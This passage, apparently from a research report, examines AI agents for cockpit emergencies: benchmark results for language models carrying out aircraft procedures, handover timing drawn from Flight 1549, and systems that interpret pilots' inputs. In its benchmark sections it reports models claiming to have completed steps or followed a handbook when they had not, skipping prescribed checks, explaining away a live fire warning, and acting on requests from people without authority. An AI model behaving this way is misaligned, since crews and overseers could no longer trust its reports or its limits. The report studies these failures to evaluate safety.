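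Jones and colleagues used simulations of an autonomous naval ship to identify the knowledge that such a process needs. In one scenario, the ship has to return to port urgently but discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. A policy that weighed the value of a rescue against that of reaching port did reasonably well overall, but the ship sometimes turned away after spotting the sailor, which most people would regard as a breach of duty. A revised policy never abandoned a sailor the ship had found, and did nearly as well overall. In aviation too, a rule's importance can change during a task. For example, an agent might reasonably decide not to search for a missing aircraft when fuel is low, but it would need a much stronger reason to leave survivors it has already found.

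In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can defend only one. A ranking of rules doesn't help, because the same duty applies to all four. Across 1,000 simulated runs, the agent avoided more ransom when it combined each ship's ransom value with the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest or most valuable ship. A cockpit agent could face a similar problem if two failures had the same priority in ECAM. It would have to compare how much each procedure could achieve in the time left.

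The agent also did worse when it ignored a message from its commanders that more merchant ships now carried water cannons and could defend themselves. The researchers argue that an agent should consider who sent such information, because a rumour on social media would deserve less weight. In another example, for which they give no simulation results, the agent has to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting a drifting object. It uses a small drone to mark the object with a beacon, so that it can deal with the pirates first and inspect the object later. An agent that only ranked the two original options would not find this solution.

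These examples illustrate the process, but they are weak evidence that it would work in a cockpit. The researchers assumed that the agent had the relevant knowledge, and they did not study what people would choose. They say that their list of required knowledge may not be sufficient for every conflict, and that no earlier method covers the whole list. They also acknowledge that searching for information and comparing options may take too long when the agent has to respond quickly; the whole emergency over New York lasted three and a half minutes.

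### Carry on, hand over or make a new plan

An agent that finds a procedure's assumptions are false can still continue with the steps, which works well when the mismatch is small or the remaining steps help. The Qantas crew followed most of their procedures with good results, even though their aircraft had far more damage than usual.

Carrying on fails when the procedure can't finish in time. An agent on Flight 1549 could have checked this with simple arithmetic. The checklist gave an average descent rate of 1,600 feet per minute when gliding, so from 3,060 feet:

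time available = 3,060 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 1.9 minutes, or 115 seconds

The restart section included three waits of 30 seconds, which left an estimated 25 seconds for all its other steps and for preparing to land. The estimate was pessimistic, since the aircraft stayed in the air for 193 seconds after reaching its highest point, but the crew still did not finish the section. Even without knowing that the engines were beyond repair, the agent could have seen that it was unlikely to finish the full sequence in time.

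Handing over to a person makes sense when a decision needs evidence or judgment that the agent lacks. A person can look at a wing, question a passenger or decide how much risk to accept for people on the ground, but needs time to understand the situation and then act. If an agent on Flight 1549 had handed over only after the last restart attempt failed, a pilot would have had 59 seconds before touchdown. The aircraft passed through 270 feet about five seconds into that time. If the pilot needed the 35 seconds that investigators allowed for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, only 24 seconds would have remained to fly the approach.

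Suppose instead that the pilot needed 35 seconds to decide and the same 59 seconds that the crew took from calling for the flaps to touching down. Touchdown came 212 seconds after the bird strike:

latest handover = 212 − 35 − 59 = 118 seconds after the strike

The agent would therefore have had to hand over about nine seconds after the first officer reached the step for engines that had not restarted. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the pilot was already paying attention. A remote supervisor watching several aircraft would probably need longer, and by then most of the landing options would be gone. The agent should start the handover when it first detects the mismatch, instead of waiting until it runs out of steps.

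An agent can also make matters worse by handing over every task. The captain of Flight 1549 was flying, talking to air traffic control and choosing a landing place, and the NTSB attributes his trouble holding the intended speed partly to workload and stress. An agent that let him choose where to land but kept control of the speed would have left him with less to do. It would also have had to tell him which tasks it had kept, or each might have assumed that the other was watching the speed.

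The remaining policy is to build a new plan. This may be the only choice if nobody can respond in time, but the new plan will not have been tested. It fails when the agent is wrong about the aircraft's condition. For example, an agent that relies only on the gauges to correct a fuel imbalance might pump fuel into a leaking tank. An agent can also invent a plan that looks efficient because nobody told it about a danger the original procedure was written to avoid.

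An agent can reduce this risk by changing the procedure as little as possible. The captain of Flight 1549 started the auxiliary power unit earlier than the procedure called for, and the crew skipped the restart speed, which they could not reach. To make similar changes, an agent would need to know each step's purpose and preconditions, which written procedures often leave out. It would also have to follow the safety constraints that still applied.

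The agent can often begin before anyone has chosen a plan. Starting the auxiliary power unit would have been useful whether the aircraft returned to an airport, restarted an engine or landed on the river. If the agent identifies and completes such steps first, a person has more time to make the decision that can't be reversed.

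## How reliably language models carry out emergency procedures

An agent must be able to carry out a procedure before anyone can trust it to adapt one. *AeroCopilotBench*, developed at Beihang University in China, provides the most direct evidence on whether language models can carry out procedures. It tests models on the emergency procedures of a particular aircraft in an interactive cockpit, and its developers know of no earlier test that does this.

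The model acts as the pilot monitoring while an imaginary captain flies. Each run starts with a message from the captain giving the model its assignment, and the captain says nothing more. The model has 12 software tools. With four of them, it can list the cockpit's systems, read one, set one, or end the run. The other eight look up stored information such as weather reports, performance figures and regulations. Every task offers the same 12 tools, so the model can't infer from them what has gone wrong.

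The tasks cover two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180 Seminole. The Seminole also has retractable landing gear and propellers that the crew can feather. Because it has two engines, a model may have to identify which one failed before acting, which the TransAsia crew failed to do. The researchers encoded 12 emergencies from the two aircraft's handbooks and turned them into 73 tasks by changing details such as which engine fails, whether resetting the alternator works, and the initial switch settings.

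There are 259 safety constraints across the tasks, but only 40 are distinct. One forbids feathering the propeller of the working engine. Another forbids switching off electrical power during a forced landing until the landing is assured. A third requires the Piper to stay at or above 56 knots, the lowest airspeed at which a pilot can control it on one engine.

### What counts as success

Each of the 12 models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The main score is the share of runs that met every goal and broke no safety constraint.

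The researchers also report a more lenient score, the mean outcome. Each run scores the share of its goals that the model met, or zero if the model missed a critical goal. In a task with ten goals, three of them critical, a model that meets nine, including the critical three, gets 0.9 on this score but fails on the main one. A model that meets all ten but briefly opens the vents during a fire gets 1 on this score and also fails on the main one.

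| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs with no safety breach | Tasks on which all three runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
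| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

In most failed runs, the model did not finish the procedure. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 (66.6 percent) met every critical goal but missed at least one other goal. Another 516 missed a critical goal, and the remaining 20 met every goal but broke a safety constraint.

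Some of the unfinished runs would probably have ended well in a real aircraft. The main score treats a cabin heater left off after a fire the same as a fire left burning. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean outcome was 0.935, so it usually met most of the goals even when it failed. But if the model does not rearm a standby battery, the crew could be left without electricity if the alternator fails later. A captain who thinks the procedure is finished has no reason to check the battery.

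The 20 completed but unsafe runs make up only about 2 percent of the runs that met every goal. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome (28 percent) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent can share a patient's records without consent and still complete its task, whereas a model that opens the vents during a fire has usually also failed to put the fire out. The low rate in the cockpit may therefore not carry over to procedures in which a forbidden shortcut works.

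### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all three runs on 53.4 percent of the tasks. If it had the same 72.6 percent chance on every task, the expected figure would be lower:

0.726³ ≈ 38 percent

The model did better than this because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. A designer could therefore limit it to the emergencies it handles well, but three runs are too few to identify them. A model with an 80 percent chance of success on a task would still pass all three runs about half the time.

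The weaker models were also inconsistent. Across all 12 models, in 268 of the 876 combinations of model and task (30.6 percent), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

The ranking of the models changes from one emergency to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 97.2 percent of its runs on an in-flight engine failure in the Piper but in only one of 12 on an engine fire in the same aircraft. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in eight of its 12 engine-fire runs and in all 30 of its runs on restarting the Cessna's engine, compared with 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the restart. Eight of the 12 models succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on alternator failures in the Piper.

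The electrical fire in the Cessna was among the hardest emergencies. It had ten tasks, and each model made 30 attempts in total. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 14, DeepSeek V4 Pro in four, GLM-5.1 in one and the other nine models in none.

### One failed run

The researchers published one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts at the electrical fire procedure alongside a correct one. In the failed attempt, the model did not switch off the standby battery, which is the first step, but it carried out every other step that comes before the fire check. At turn 10 it wrote that "the standby battery should probably stay in ARM for normal operation".

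In the simulator, the electrical fire can't go out while the standby battery is armed. The model checked the warnings five more times, and the electrical fire warning was still on each time. It also read the standby battery's setting but didn't change it. It then wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things".

It then opened the vents, turned the master switch back on and restored power to both avionics buses. Five of its settings broke safety constraints because they let in outside air before the fire was out or restored power too early. It ended the run with the warning still lit.

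The first mistake was only an omission, and the model had enough information to find it. If a warning stays on after the extinguisher has been used, the warning may be faulty, or someone may have missed a step. Rechecking the list of switches would have helped the model tell which. Its explanation required no further checks and made the next steps look safe. A mask with access to the true state of the fire, like the one described earlier for the vents, would have blocked all five breaches, but it would not have switched off the standby battery, so the fire would have kept burning.

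Other runs went wrong in a similar way. In one, Qwen3.7 Max described the same warning as probably "latched", meaning that it stays on after its cause has gone. The fire in the simulator was real, although a pilot who knows the aircraft might sometimes be right to call a warning latched.

### Forgotten steps and plausible reasons

To find out why runs fail, the researchers read all 557 failed runs by four models that show their reasoning as text. They used six labels, and a run could have more than one:

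- The model never carried out or mentioned a required step in any run of that emergency.
- It gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the handbook.
- It read a warning or an unmet requirement and went ahead anyway.
- It listed a step and then left it out, or claimed to have done a step that it had not.
- It left out a step that it had carried out in another run, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, with no visible reason.
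- It misread an instrument, the state of a system or the instructions.

The researchers applied the fifth label, inconsistent execution, to 54.4 percent of the failed runs, more than any other label. It means that a model could do a step but sometimes didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four models, but a separate count suggests it has the same problem. It omitted 25 steps in its failed runs, and in 88 percent of those cases it had carried out the step in another run of the same task. An ordinary program that tracks a checklist could catch many such omissions, because it only has to check whether an item is still open.

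The second label, a stated reason that conflicts with the handbook, applied to 39.1 percent. Five of these reasons came up in at least three of the four models:

| Emergency | What the handbook requires | What the models did | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna, electrical fire still burning | Keep outside air out | Opened the vents | To clear the smoke |
| Cessna, electrical fire out and power needed | Restore power and cabin air | Left the heat, standby battery or avionics off | Isolation is safer after a fire |
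| Cessna, high voltage | Switch off the first avionics bus | Left it on | The crew needs radios and navigation |
| Piper, engine fire | Open the cowl flap, which lets cooling air through the engine compartment | Closed it | To starve the fire of air |
| Piper, propeller turning too fast | Reduce power and speed but keep the engine running | Shut the engine down | The device that controls propeller speed has failed |

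Each reason would sound sensible to someone without the handbook open. Cutting off a fire's air is the right idea for the Cessna's cabin vents, but it leads to the wrong setting for the Piper's cowl flap. The error is harder for a captain to catch than a forgotten step because the model can give a convincing argument for it.

Better models seem to forget less, but they don't seem to make fewer mistakes through their reasoning. The researchers counted every unmet goal and broken constraint in the 557 runs. The weakest of the four models had 526 failures with no visible reason, and the strongest had 114. Each model had between 117 and 164 failures with a visible reason. The split between the two groups is probably less clear than it appears, because the written reasoning may not be what actually caused an action.

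The results from all 12 models show the same pattern. The five shared reasons occur in four emergencies, which make up 20 of the 73 tasks. A 10-point difference between models in overall success went with a difference of about 12 points on the other 53 tasks but only about 4 points on these 20. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because the difference was about 14 points on 20 comparison tasks that the four weakest models found equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 80 percent of its runs on the comparison tasks and in 40 percent on the tasks with the shared reasons. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose the four emergencies after reading the failures of four of the 12 models. Still, it suggests that waiting for a generally better model is a poor way to correct a belief that is reasonable in most aircraft but wrong in this one.

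### Tests of knowledge and of prediction

Most other aviation tests for language models consist of questions and don't give the model a cockpit to operate. To compare the two kinds of test, the Beihang researchers also ran a quiz of 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Six of the models they tested answered between 74 and 89 percent of the questions correctly, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12 to 59 percent. Qwen3.5 397B did about as well on the quiz as DeepSeek V4 Pro but succeeded less than half as often in the cockpit.

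*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) is a public test of 300 multiple-choice questions, about half on airport ground operations and most of the rest on international and US regulations. The best of 44 models, GPT-5.5, answered 82.7 percent correctly, up from a best score of roughly 75 percent in early 2025. Human experts scored about 95 percent, but that figure comes from a small group of conference visitors who answered some of the questions, so the 12-point gap is a rough estimate. Brooker and Hughes deliberately leave out safety-critical functions and warn that a high score does not make a model fit for use.

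They also found that some answers marked wrong were correct, because the answer key was mistaken on two of the hardest questions. Almost every model had disagreed with the key on both. On another question, the models made a mistake that resembles the cockpit failures. One airport's manual requires a safety cone under the tail of an arriving aircraft, but nearly all the models chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice at airports.

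Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PilotBench*, measure something different again. Their 41 models receive data from real flights in two types of light aircraft and predict what the aircraft will do next, including its speed, altitude and angle of bank. The data cover 708 flight segments, and the models carry out no procedures. The overall score has two parts:

score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × instruction score

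The researchers calculate the second part, the instruction score, from whether an answer has all its fields, valid values and the right format, though they describe it as measuring how well a model follows instructions and complies with safety requirements. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would obey a safety rule. The score is still useful for detecting badly formatted answers. QVQ-72B-Preview was almost as accurate as the best model but produced a usable format only 2.7 percent of the time.

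In a smaller comparison, a program designed for forecasting had an average error of 7.01, against 11.28 to 13.59 for the language models. The language models did worst during climb and approach, when speed, altitude and aircraft settings change together. This is one reason *AeroCopilotBench* leaves the flying to the captain.

*FLY-EVAL++*, a follow-up by Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), scores safety separately. A model loses points for errors large enough to affect a safety judgment, such as an airspeed wrong by several knots. Of 66 models, 45 did not produce complete, valid answers often enough for a full evaluation. Among the rest, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly the same general accuracy, at 91.8 and 92.6 percent, but safety scores of 64.5 and 92.7 percent. An average over many quantities can hide an error in one that matters. The test does not cover emergencies or airliners.

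### When the model has the procedure in front of it

*AeroCopilotBench* instructed the models to recall the emergency procedures from their own aviation knowledge and gave them neither the text nor a tool to look it up. The success rates therefore depend on both remembering what a particular handbook requires and carrying it out. Both handbooks are public, so some models may have seen them in training, but the scores don't separately measure how much they retained.

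A real assistant would normally have the handbook, which should help most where general knowledge leads a model astray. To repeat the error about the Piper's cowl flap, for example, a model would have to contradict the text in front of it. The handbook may help less with forgotten steps, since the models often carried those out in other runs without it. *LeRAAT* already supplies a language model with passages from the manuals of a specific aircraft in a flight simulator, so testing this should be feasible. Nobody seems to have published results for the 73 tasks with the handbook supplied, or for models newer than the original 12. The researchers also give no results for human pilots, which would show how demanding the strict score is.

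Tests in other fields suggest that models need more than the text of a procedure to follow it reliably. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, gave four models written procedures from 13 kinds of work, including aircraft inspection. In one condition, a model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server sent each step only after the model reported that it had finished the previous one.

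The models followed the procedure in 76 to 95 percent of runs when given all of it at once, and in 95 to 99 percent when given one step at a time. This measure is lenient, because a run counts if the model used at least half of the expected tools, in any order. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the four models did slightly worse with one step at a time. Receiving one step at a time clearly helped the smallest model reach correct answers by following the procedure, raising its rate from 61.0 to 67.5 percent, but the larger models did not improve.

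The most worrying result came from a task that involved checking the identity of businesses. With the whole procedure available, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs in which it had skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. A model that did the same in a cockpit would name the right failed engine without comparing the instruments. A captain who saw only the answer could not tell that the model had skipped the comparison until it named the wrong engine.

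Releasing one step at a time worked best for procedures with a fixed sequence. It did badly on some branching procedures, where a model had to look ahead to choose the right path. Correct answers reached by following the procedure fell by 21.6 points on a video classification task and by 2.2 points on aircraft inspection. The method may therefore suit a routine checklist better than an emergency procedure, which tends to branch more. The researchers suggest having the server choose the branch, but it would then need a reliable reading of the aircraft's state.

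A longer document makes the task harder. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave models 65 office tasks at fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed details such as spending limits and who could approve requests, so that models could not rely on what they remembered about similar companies. A trial passed only if the model did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best of 30 configurations passed 36.2 percent of trials. Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading scores, which fits the pattern in the cockpit, where models nearly finished procedures.

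These results probably understate what a model could do with an aircraft checklist, which is much shorter and tells the reader what to do next. But two of the failures that Panavas and colleagues describe also occurred in the cockpit. Models made a required check and then acted against its result, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did with the fire warning, and they reported that they had complied when they had not.

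In the office tasks, models sometimes acted on a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it, even though the handbook prohibited the action. *AeroCopilotBench* could not have shown this failure, because the simulated captain never made such a request and the models had instructions to act without asking him clarifying questions. The 2,628 runs therefore provide no evidence about what a model would do if the captain told it to open the vents while the fire was still burning.

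## Recognising that an operator's input departs from the procedure

The agent has to judge both whether an operator's input departs from the procedure and why. A captain who reaches for the vents during an electrical fire may have picked the wrong control, may believe the fire is out, or may have decided that smoke in the cabin is now the greater danger. The input breaks the same rule in each case, but the agent would need to respond differently.

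### From expectation to explanation

Suppose a Boeing 767 is cruising on autopilot when a controller clears it to descend. The agent expects the pilots to set the new altitude and use vertical navigation, a mode that follows the descent path stored in the flight computer. Instead, one of them sets the altitude and presses the switch for flight level change, a mode that heads for the selected altitude without following the stored path. The agent could interpret this in five steps:

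1. Predict which inputs would make sense now, given the aircraft's state, the clearance and the active procedure.
2. Compare the input with those predictions. The flight level change switch matches none of them.
3. Look for another procedure or goal that would explain the input. Flight level change is another way to descend.
4. If there is time, wait for more evidence, such as the mode engaging and the aircraft starting down towards the cleared altitude.
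5. Classify the input, or record that its cause is still unknown.

*GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) describes a NASA-published program that tracked pilots' actions in much this way. To make its predictions, the program stored the flight plan's limits and applied any temporary instructions on top of them. For example, if the plan requires 10,000 feet and 250 knots at some point and a controller assigns 12,000 feet, the new altitude replaces the old one but the speed limit still applies.

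An agent comparing an input with its predictions has to consider more than which control the pilot moved. A new altitude setting fits a clearance only if it matches the cleared altitude. Who set it may also matter, so the GT-CATS model can assign an action to a particular crew member.

The effect of an input can also depend on the aircraft's mode. Callantine and colleagues discuss an Airbus A320 crash in which the pilots entered a lower target altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already selected. This automatically engaged open descent, the idle-engine mode from the San Francisco incident. The same entry at 205 feet away might not have led to the accident. An agent that recorded only that the pilots had selected a lower altitude would have missed the danger.

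An agent needs an order in which to search for other explanations. OPAL, a program used in the US Air Force's Pilot's Associate project, first checked whether an action belonged to a procedure already in progress. It then tried the plans the pilot appeared to be following, and finally any other plan or goal that fitted the situation. It labelled the action a possible error only if none of these explained it. This order gives the pilot the benefit of the doubt, but an agent with a large enough library of plans could find a plausible explanation for almost any mistake.

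How long the agent can wait depends on how soon the input could do harm:

time available to wait = time until harm − time needed to correct the input

Suppose a controller has cleared an aircraft to 5,000 feet, but the pilot sets 4,000. At 7,000 feet and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft will reach 5,000 feet in 80 seconds. If a warning, a reply and levelling off take 30 seconds in total, the agent can wait up to 50 seconds to see whether the pilot corrects the setting. By 5,500 feet, only 20 seconds remain, which is too little time for the agent to prevent an overshoot.

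### Kinds of conflicting input

| Class | Cockpit example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless change of order | In the Cessna fire procedure, the pilot closes the vents just before switching off the master switch | Both steps still come before the fire check, and no safety constraint forbids the order |
| Slip | A captain turning the heading knob also presses it and changes the autopilot's mode | The mode changes, but the crew carries on as if it had not |
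| Omission | A crew with an engine fire has not shut off fuel to the engine | The step is overdue and no other action has replaced it |
| Action taken too early | A pilot tries to start a descent with flight level change before setting a lower altitude | The step belongs to the procedure, but its precondition does not hold |
| Another valid method | A pilot descends with flight level change instead of vertical navigation | The aircraft still does what the clearance requires |
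| Deliberate change of plan | A captain turns towards a nearer airport because a passenger is seriously ill | Several inputs fit the new destination, or the captain announces it |
| Misheard instruction | A controller assigns 11,000 feet and the pilot sets 10,000 | The setting fits what the pilot read back but not what the controller said |
| Instruction from someone without authority | A first officer calls for an abandoned takeoff at an airline where only the captain may do so | The instruction may suit the situation, but not the role of the person giving it |

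The slip in the table comes from the approach to Atlanta that Wiener reprints. The crew had few clues. The mode display changed, but the bar that showed whether to bank stayed centred, and the drift was too small to see on a map with a 20-mile scale. An agent reading the mode directly could have noticed the mismatch at once. Lyu's *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection* proposes a detector for such cases. The detector infers the pilot's intent by comparing the target the pilot has set with the aircraft's current state, infers the automation's intent separately, and flags any difference between the two.

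Omissions are harder to recognise because nothing happens at the moment of the mistake. In 2007, American Airlines Flight 1400 had an engine fire after leaving St. Louis. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times, for instance to tell the flight attendants they were going back. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the NTSB partly blamed the failures that followed in other systems on the resulting delay in critical steps, such as shutting off the engine's fuel. An unfinished checklist is normal while a crew divides its attention, so an agent would need a deadline for the fuel step to distinguish a pause from an omission.

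An input can also belong to more than one class. A pilot who mishears a clearance sets the altitude he intends to set, so the movement does not look like a slip. The agent can detect the mistake only if it has its own record of what the controller said. An intended action can still be a mistake, as when the TransAsia pilot shut down the working engine.

Sometimes the agent is wrong about a departure. It may have a faulty sensor reading, have missed a clearance, or be following a procedure that the crew has abandoned. According to Mosier and colleagues, the Qantas 32 crew eventually stopped working through the actions for each failure and concentrated on what still worked. An agent that still treated the displayed list as the active procedure would have recorded repeated omissions, although the change helped the crew plan a landing. Several unexplained inputs that make sense together are therefore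 a reason for the agent to doubt its own understanding of the situation, whereas a single odd input among many that fit is more likely to be the operator's mistake.

### GT-CATS: predicting what pilots would do

GT-CATS, the Georgia Tech Crew Activity Tracking System, covered the autopilot modes of the Boeing 757 and 767. Its model divided a flight into phases, and each phase into functions such as climbing to an assigned altitude. Under each function it listed the modes a pilot could use, and under each mode the tasks and individual actions. Each activity had conditions, such as "the aircraft is below its assigned altitude", and the program treated the activity as expected while those conditions held.

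If an action matched no prediction, GT-CATS waited, then checked whether the action belonged to another mode that had become suitable in the meantime and was now engaged. If so, it accepted that mode as the pilot's choice and dropped its predictions for the original one. Without this step, it might have reported the unused vertical navigation switch as an omission when a pilot chose flight level change instead. It flagged any action it still could not explain as a possible error.

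Ten airline pilots qualified on these aircraft each flew five scenarios in a workstation simulator. The program could detect 15 types of action, all of them switch presses or dial settings. It could not detect what the pilots looked at or said to each other. The researchers sorted the 2,089 actions as follows:

| Result | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Predicted and correctly explained | 51% |
| Not predicted, but correctly explained after the wait | 28% |
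| Pilot errors | 2% |
| Not correctly explained, but fixable with minor changes to the program | 13% |
| Not correctly explained, and needing more research | 6% |

As built, GT-CATS therefore explained 79 percent of the actions correctly. Callantine and colleagues' figure of 94 percent is a projection that assumes the minor changes would work, and appears to include the 2 percent that were errors.

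Many of the failures came from gaps in the model. More than a third of the unexplained actions were small turns of the heading knob while the autopilot was following the programmed route. The pilots were lining up the selected heading with the route to monitor it more easily, a habit the model did not include. Some pilots also began setting up the autopilot just before 1,000 feet, but in the model this step came only after the aircraft had passed that height.

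Other actions had several possible explanations. When a pilot set a new altitude, GT-CATS might treat it as preparation for vertical navigation, but the pilot might then choose flight level change. The researchers proposed making the altitude setting a separate task, since pilots set a new altitude after every new altitude clearance, whichever mode they use. An agent can often avoid a wrong guess by not assigning a purpose to an action until it needs to.

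None of the errors threatened the flight. The most common was pressing the vertical navigation switch out of habit after engaging the autopilot, when the aircraft had already begun to level off at its assigned altitude. The 2 percent leaves out an important kind of mistake, in which a pilot turned the right dial at the right time but set the wrong number. GT-CATS explained such actions, and the researchers did not count them among these errors. The published accuracy therefore shows little about how well such a program would catch a misheard altitude.

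The test was also easier than a real flight in one respect, because the experimenters gave the program each clearance as data. In an aircraft, an agent would have to receive clearances over a data link or understand them from the radio.

### CASSY and CAMA: error or changed intent

Three of the ten pilots used more modes than the others, sometimes selecting one and immediately replacing it with another. GT-CATS misinterpreted more actions by pilots who "browsed" in this way. One remedy is to model the individual pilot as well as the procedure. Researchers at the German armed forces university in Munich were already trying this in the 1990s.

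Their first system, CASSY (Cockpit Assistant System), was for airline pilots. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports extensive simulator tests and a successful field test on a research aircraft. The British aviation regulator, the CAA, published a study that considered CASSY feasible if reliable voice recognition and a data link to air traffic control became available.

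CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft) applied the approach to military transport flights, which combine ordinary air routes with low flying over hostile territory. Lenz and Onken (2000) explain in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* that it compared the pilot's behaviour with two models. One described what handbooks and air traffic regulations required, and the other adapted to the individual pilot's habits. When the pilot's behaviour differed from both, CAMA used the goals of the mission and the flight plan to classify the difference as an error or a change of intent. It warned the pilot of an error and proposed a correction. If the pilot's intent had changed, it revised its own plan, so the pilot did not have to explain every decision.

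Having only two categories makes mistaken intentions hard to handle. If the TransAsia pilot's inputs had looked like a consistent plan to shut down the left engine, a system that simply adapted to his intent would have helped him do the wrong thing. An agent needs to check the result of an intended action separately.

Ten German Air Force transport pilots tested CAMA in a simulator in 1997 and 1998, each flying a full mission three times. Flight tests followed in March 2000. The simulator pilots rated CAMA favourably for safety and mission efficiency, but their ratings do not measure how often it misclassified a pilot's error as a change of intent, or the reverse.

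Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the methods. *FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, 2023) describes an assistant for single-pilot flying that infers the pilot's plan from a sequence of actions. It uses a planning program to search for plans that would produce those actions, which can reduce the need to list every sequence in advance. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) proposes a similar method for helicopter missions, because an assistant tied to one predefined plan stops being useful when that plan no longer fits the situation.

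Newer assistants can also track pilots' radio communication with air traffic control, as AIR-DA did in tests by DLR (2025), the German aerospace centre. Each pilot faced the same three situations with and without the assistant, while researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they decided. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the results should show how far such an assistant could support a pilot flying alone for part or all of a flight.

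DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes another European project, DARWIN, which has tested an assistant in simulated emergencies during real flights. Such trials can show whether an assistant is usable and reduces workload. An agent that must interpret conflicting inputs also needs a measured error rate for that task, and recent figures comparable to those for GT-CATS are hard to find.

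### When the pilot says "done" and the sensor disagrees

A checklist gives an agent clearer expectations than a choice of autopilot modes does. Callantine and colleagues mention a computer aid from the early 1980s that dimmed each step on a display as the crew carried it out. The aid virtually eliminated procedural errors compared with paper checklists in simulator flights by four crews.

Some modern airliners have electronic checklists. The aircraft senses certain items, such as the position of the landing gear lever, and marks them complete automatically. A pilot has to confirm items that have no sensor, such as a briefing. An agent that also listens to the crew may hear a pilot answer "done" to an item that the aircraft shows as incomplete.

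The pilot may have answered from habit, looked at the wrong switch, or moved the right lever without the system responding. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs to know what the sensor measures. A sensor on the flap lever shows the setting the pilot selected, while one on the flaps shows their actual position. The answer may also have been true when the pilot gave it. On Pan Am 799, the first officer apparently lowered the flaps before the captain raised them again.

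The sensor can also be wrong. Suppose a pilot wrongly answers "done" once in 200 checks, and the sensor wrongly shows a completed item as incomplete once in 10,000. When they disagree, the pilot is about 50 times more likely to be wrong than the sensor. But if an electrical fault raises the sensor's error rate to one in 50, the sensor becomes about four times more likely to be wrong. An agent that always believed the sensor would usually be right about these disagreements on normal flights, but after such a fault it would get most of them wrong.

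### Why base rates matter

The same reasoning applies to every unexpected input. If errors are rare, even a fairly accurate detector will raise mostly false alarms. The GT-CATS pilots made about 42 detectable inputs per flight, of which fewer than one was an error by the researchers' definition. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of other inputs. For every 1,000 inputs, 20 of them errors:

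correct alerts = 20 × 0.90 = 18

false alerts = 980 × 0.05 = 49

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or about 27 percent, would point to a real error. Cutting the false-alert rate to 1 percent would raise that share to about 64 percent.

Omissions can be even rarer. GT-CATS made 317 predictions that the pilots never fulfilled, usually because the situation had changed or they had chosen another mode. The researchers recorded only one error of omission, a failure to engage a heading mode before takeoff, so an agent that flagged every unfulfilled prediction as an omission would have been wrong 316 times.

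A warning system can be useful despite false alarms. Wiener notes that early ground proximity warning systems gave many false alarms, and that crews were sometimes unsure what had triggered an alert. The systems were still highly effective overall at preventing aircraft from flying into the ground. An agent can accept more false alarms for an input that could destroy the aircraft than for an unusual choice of autopilot mode.

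Simulator flights are a poor guide to how often crews deviate on purpose, because pilots know researchers are watching and have little reason to take shortcuts. Airlines also use line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. In early audits in the 1990s, Robert Helmreich's team at the University of Texas recorded errors on most flights and classed roughly half of them as intentional non-compliance. Only a few percent of these intentional deviations led to another error or an unsafe state. Errors caused by a lack of skill or knowledge led to those outcomes much more often. Crews know an observer is present, so the audits may still understate deliberate shortcuts.

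These proportions suggest that an agent should not assume a departure from the procedure is accidental. It also should not treat a deliberate departure as harmless just because most end well, since a crew may skip a check hundreds of times before a flight on which the check would have caught a problem.

An agent that learns from an individual pilot, as CAMA did, can also learn that pilot's departures from procedure as normal behaviour. The captain who said "I just don't do that procedure" normally skipped the taxi procedure, so a model trained on his flights would predict the omission and might stop reporting it. The agent can use his habits to explain an input, but it still has to compare the input with the written procedure.

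## Choosing whether to comply, ask or refuse

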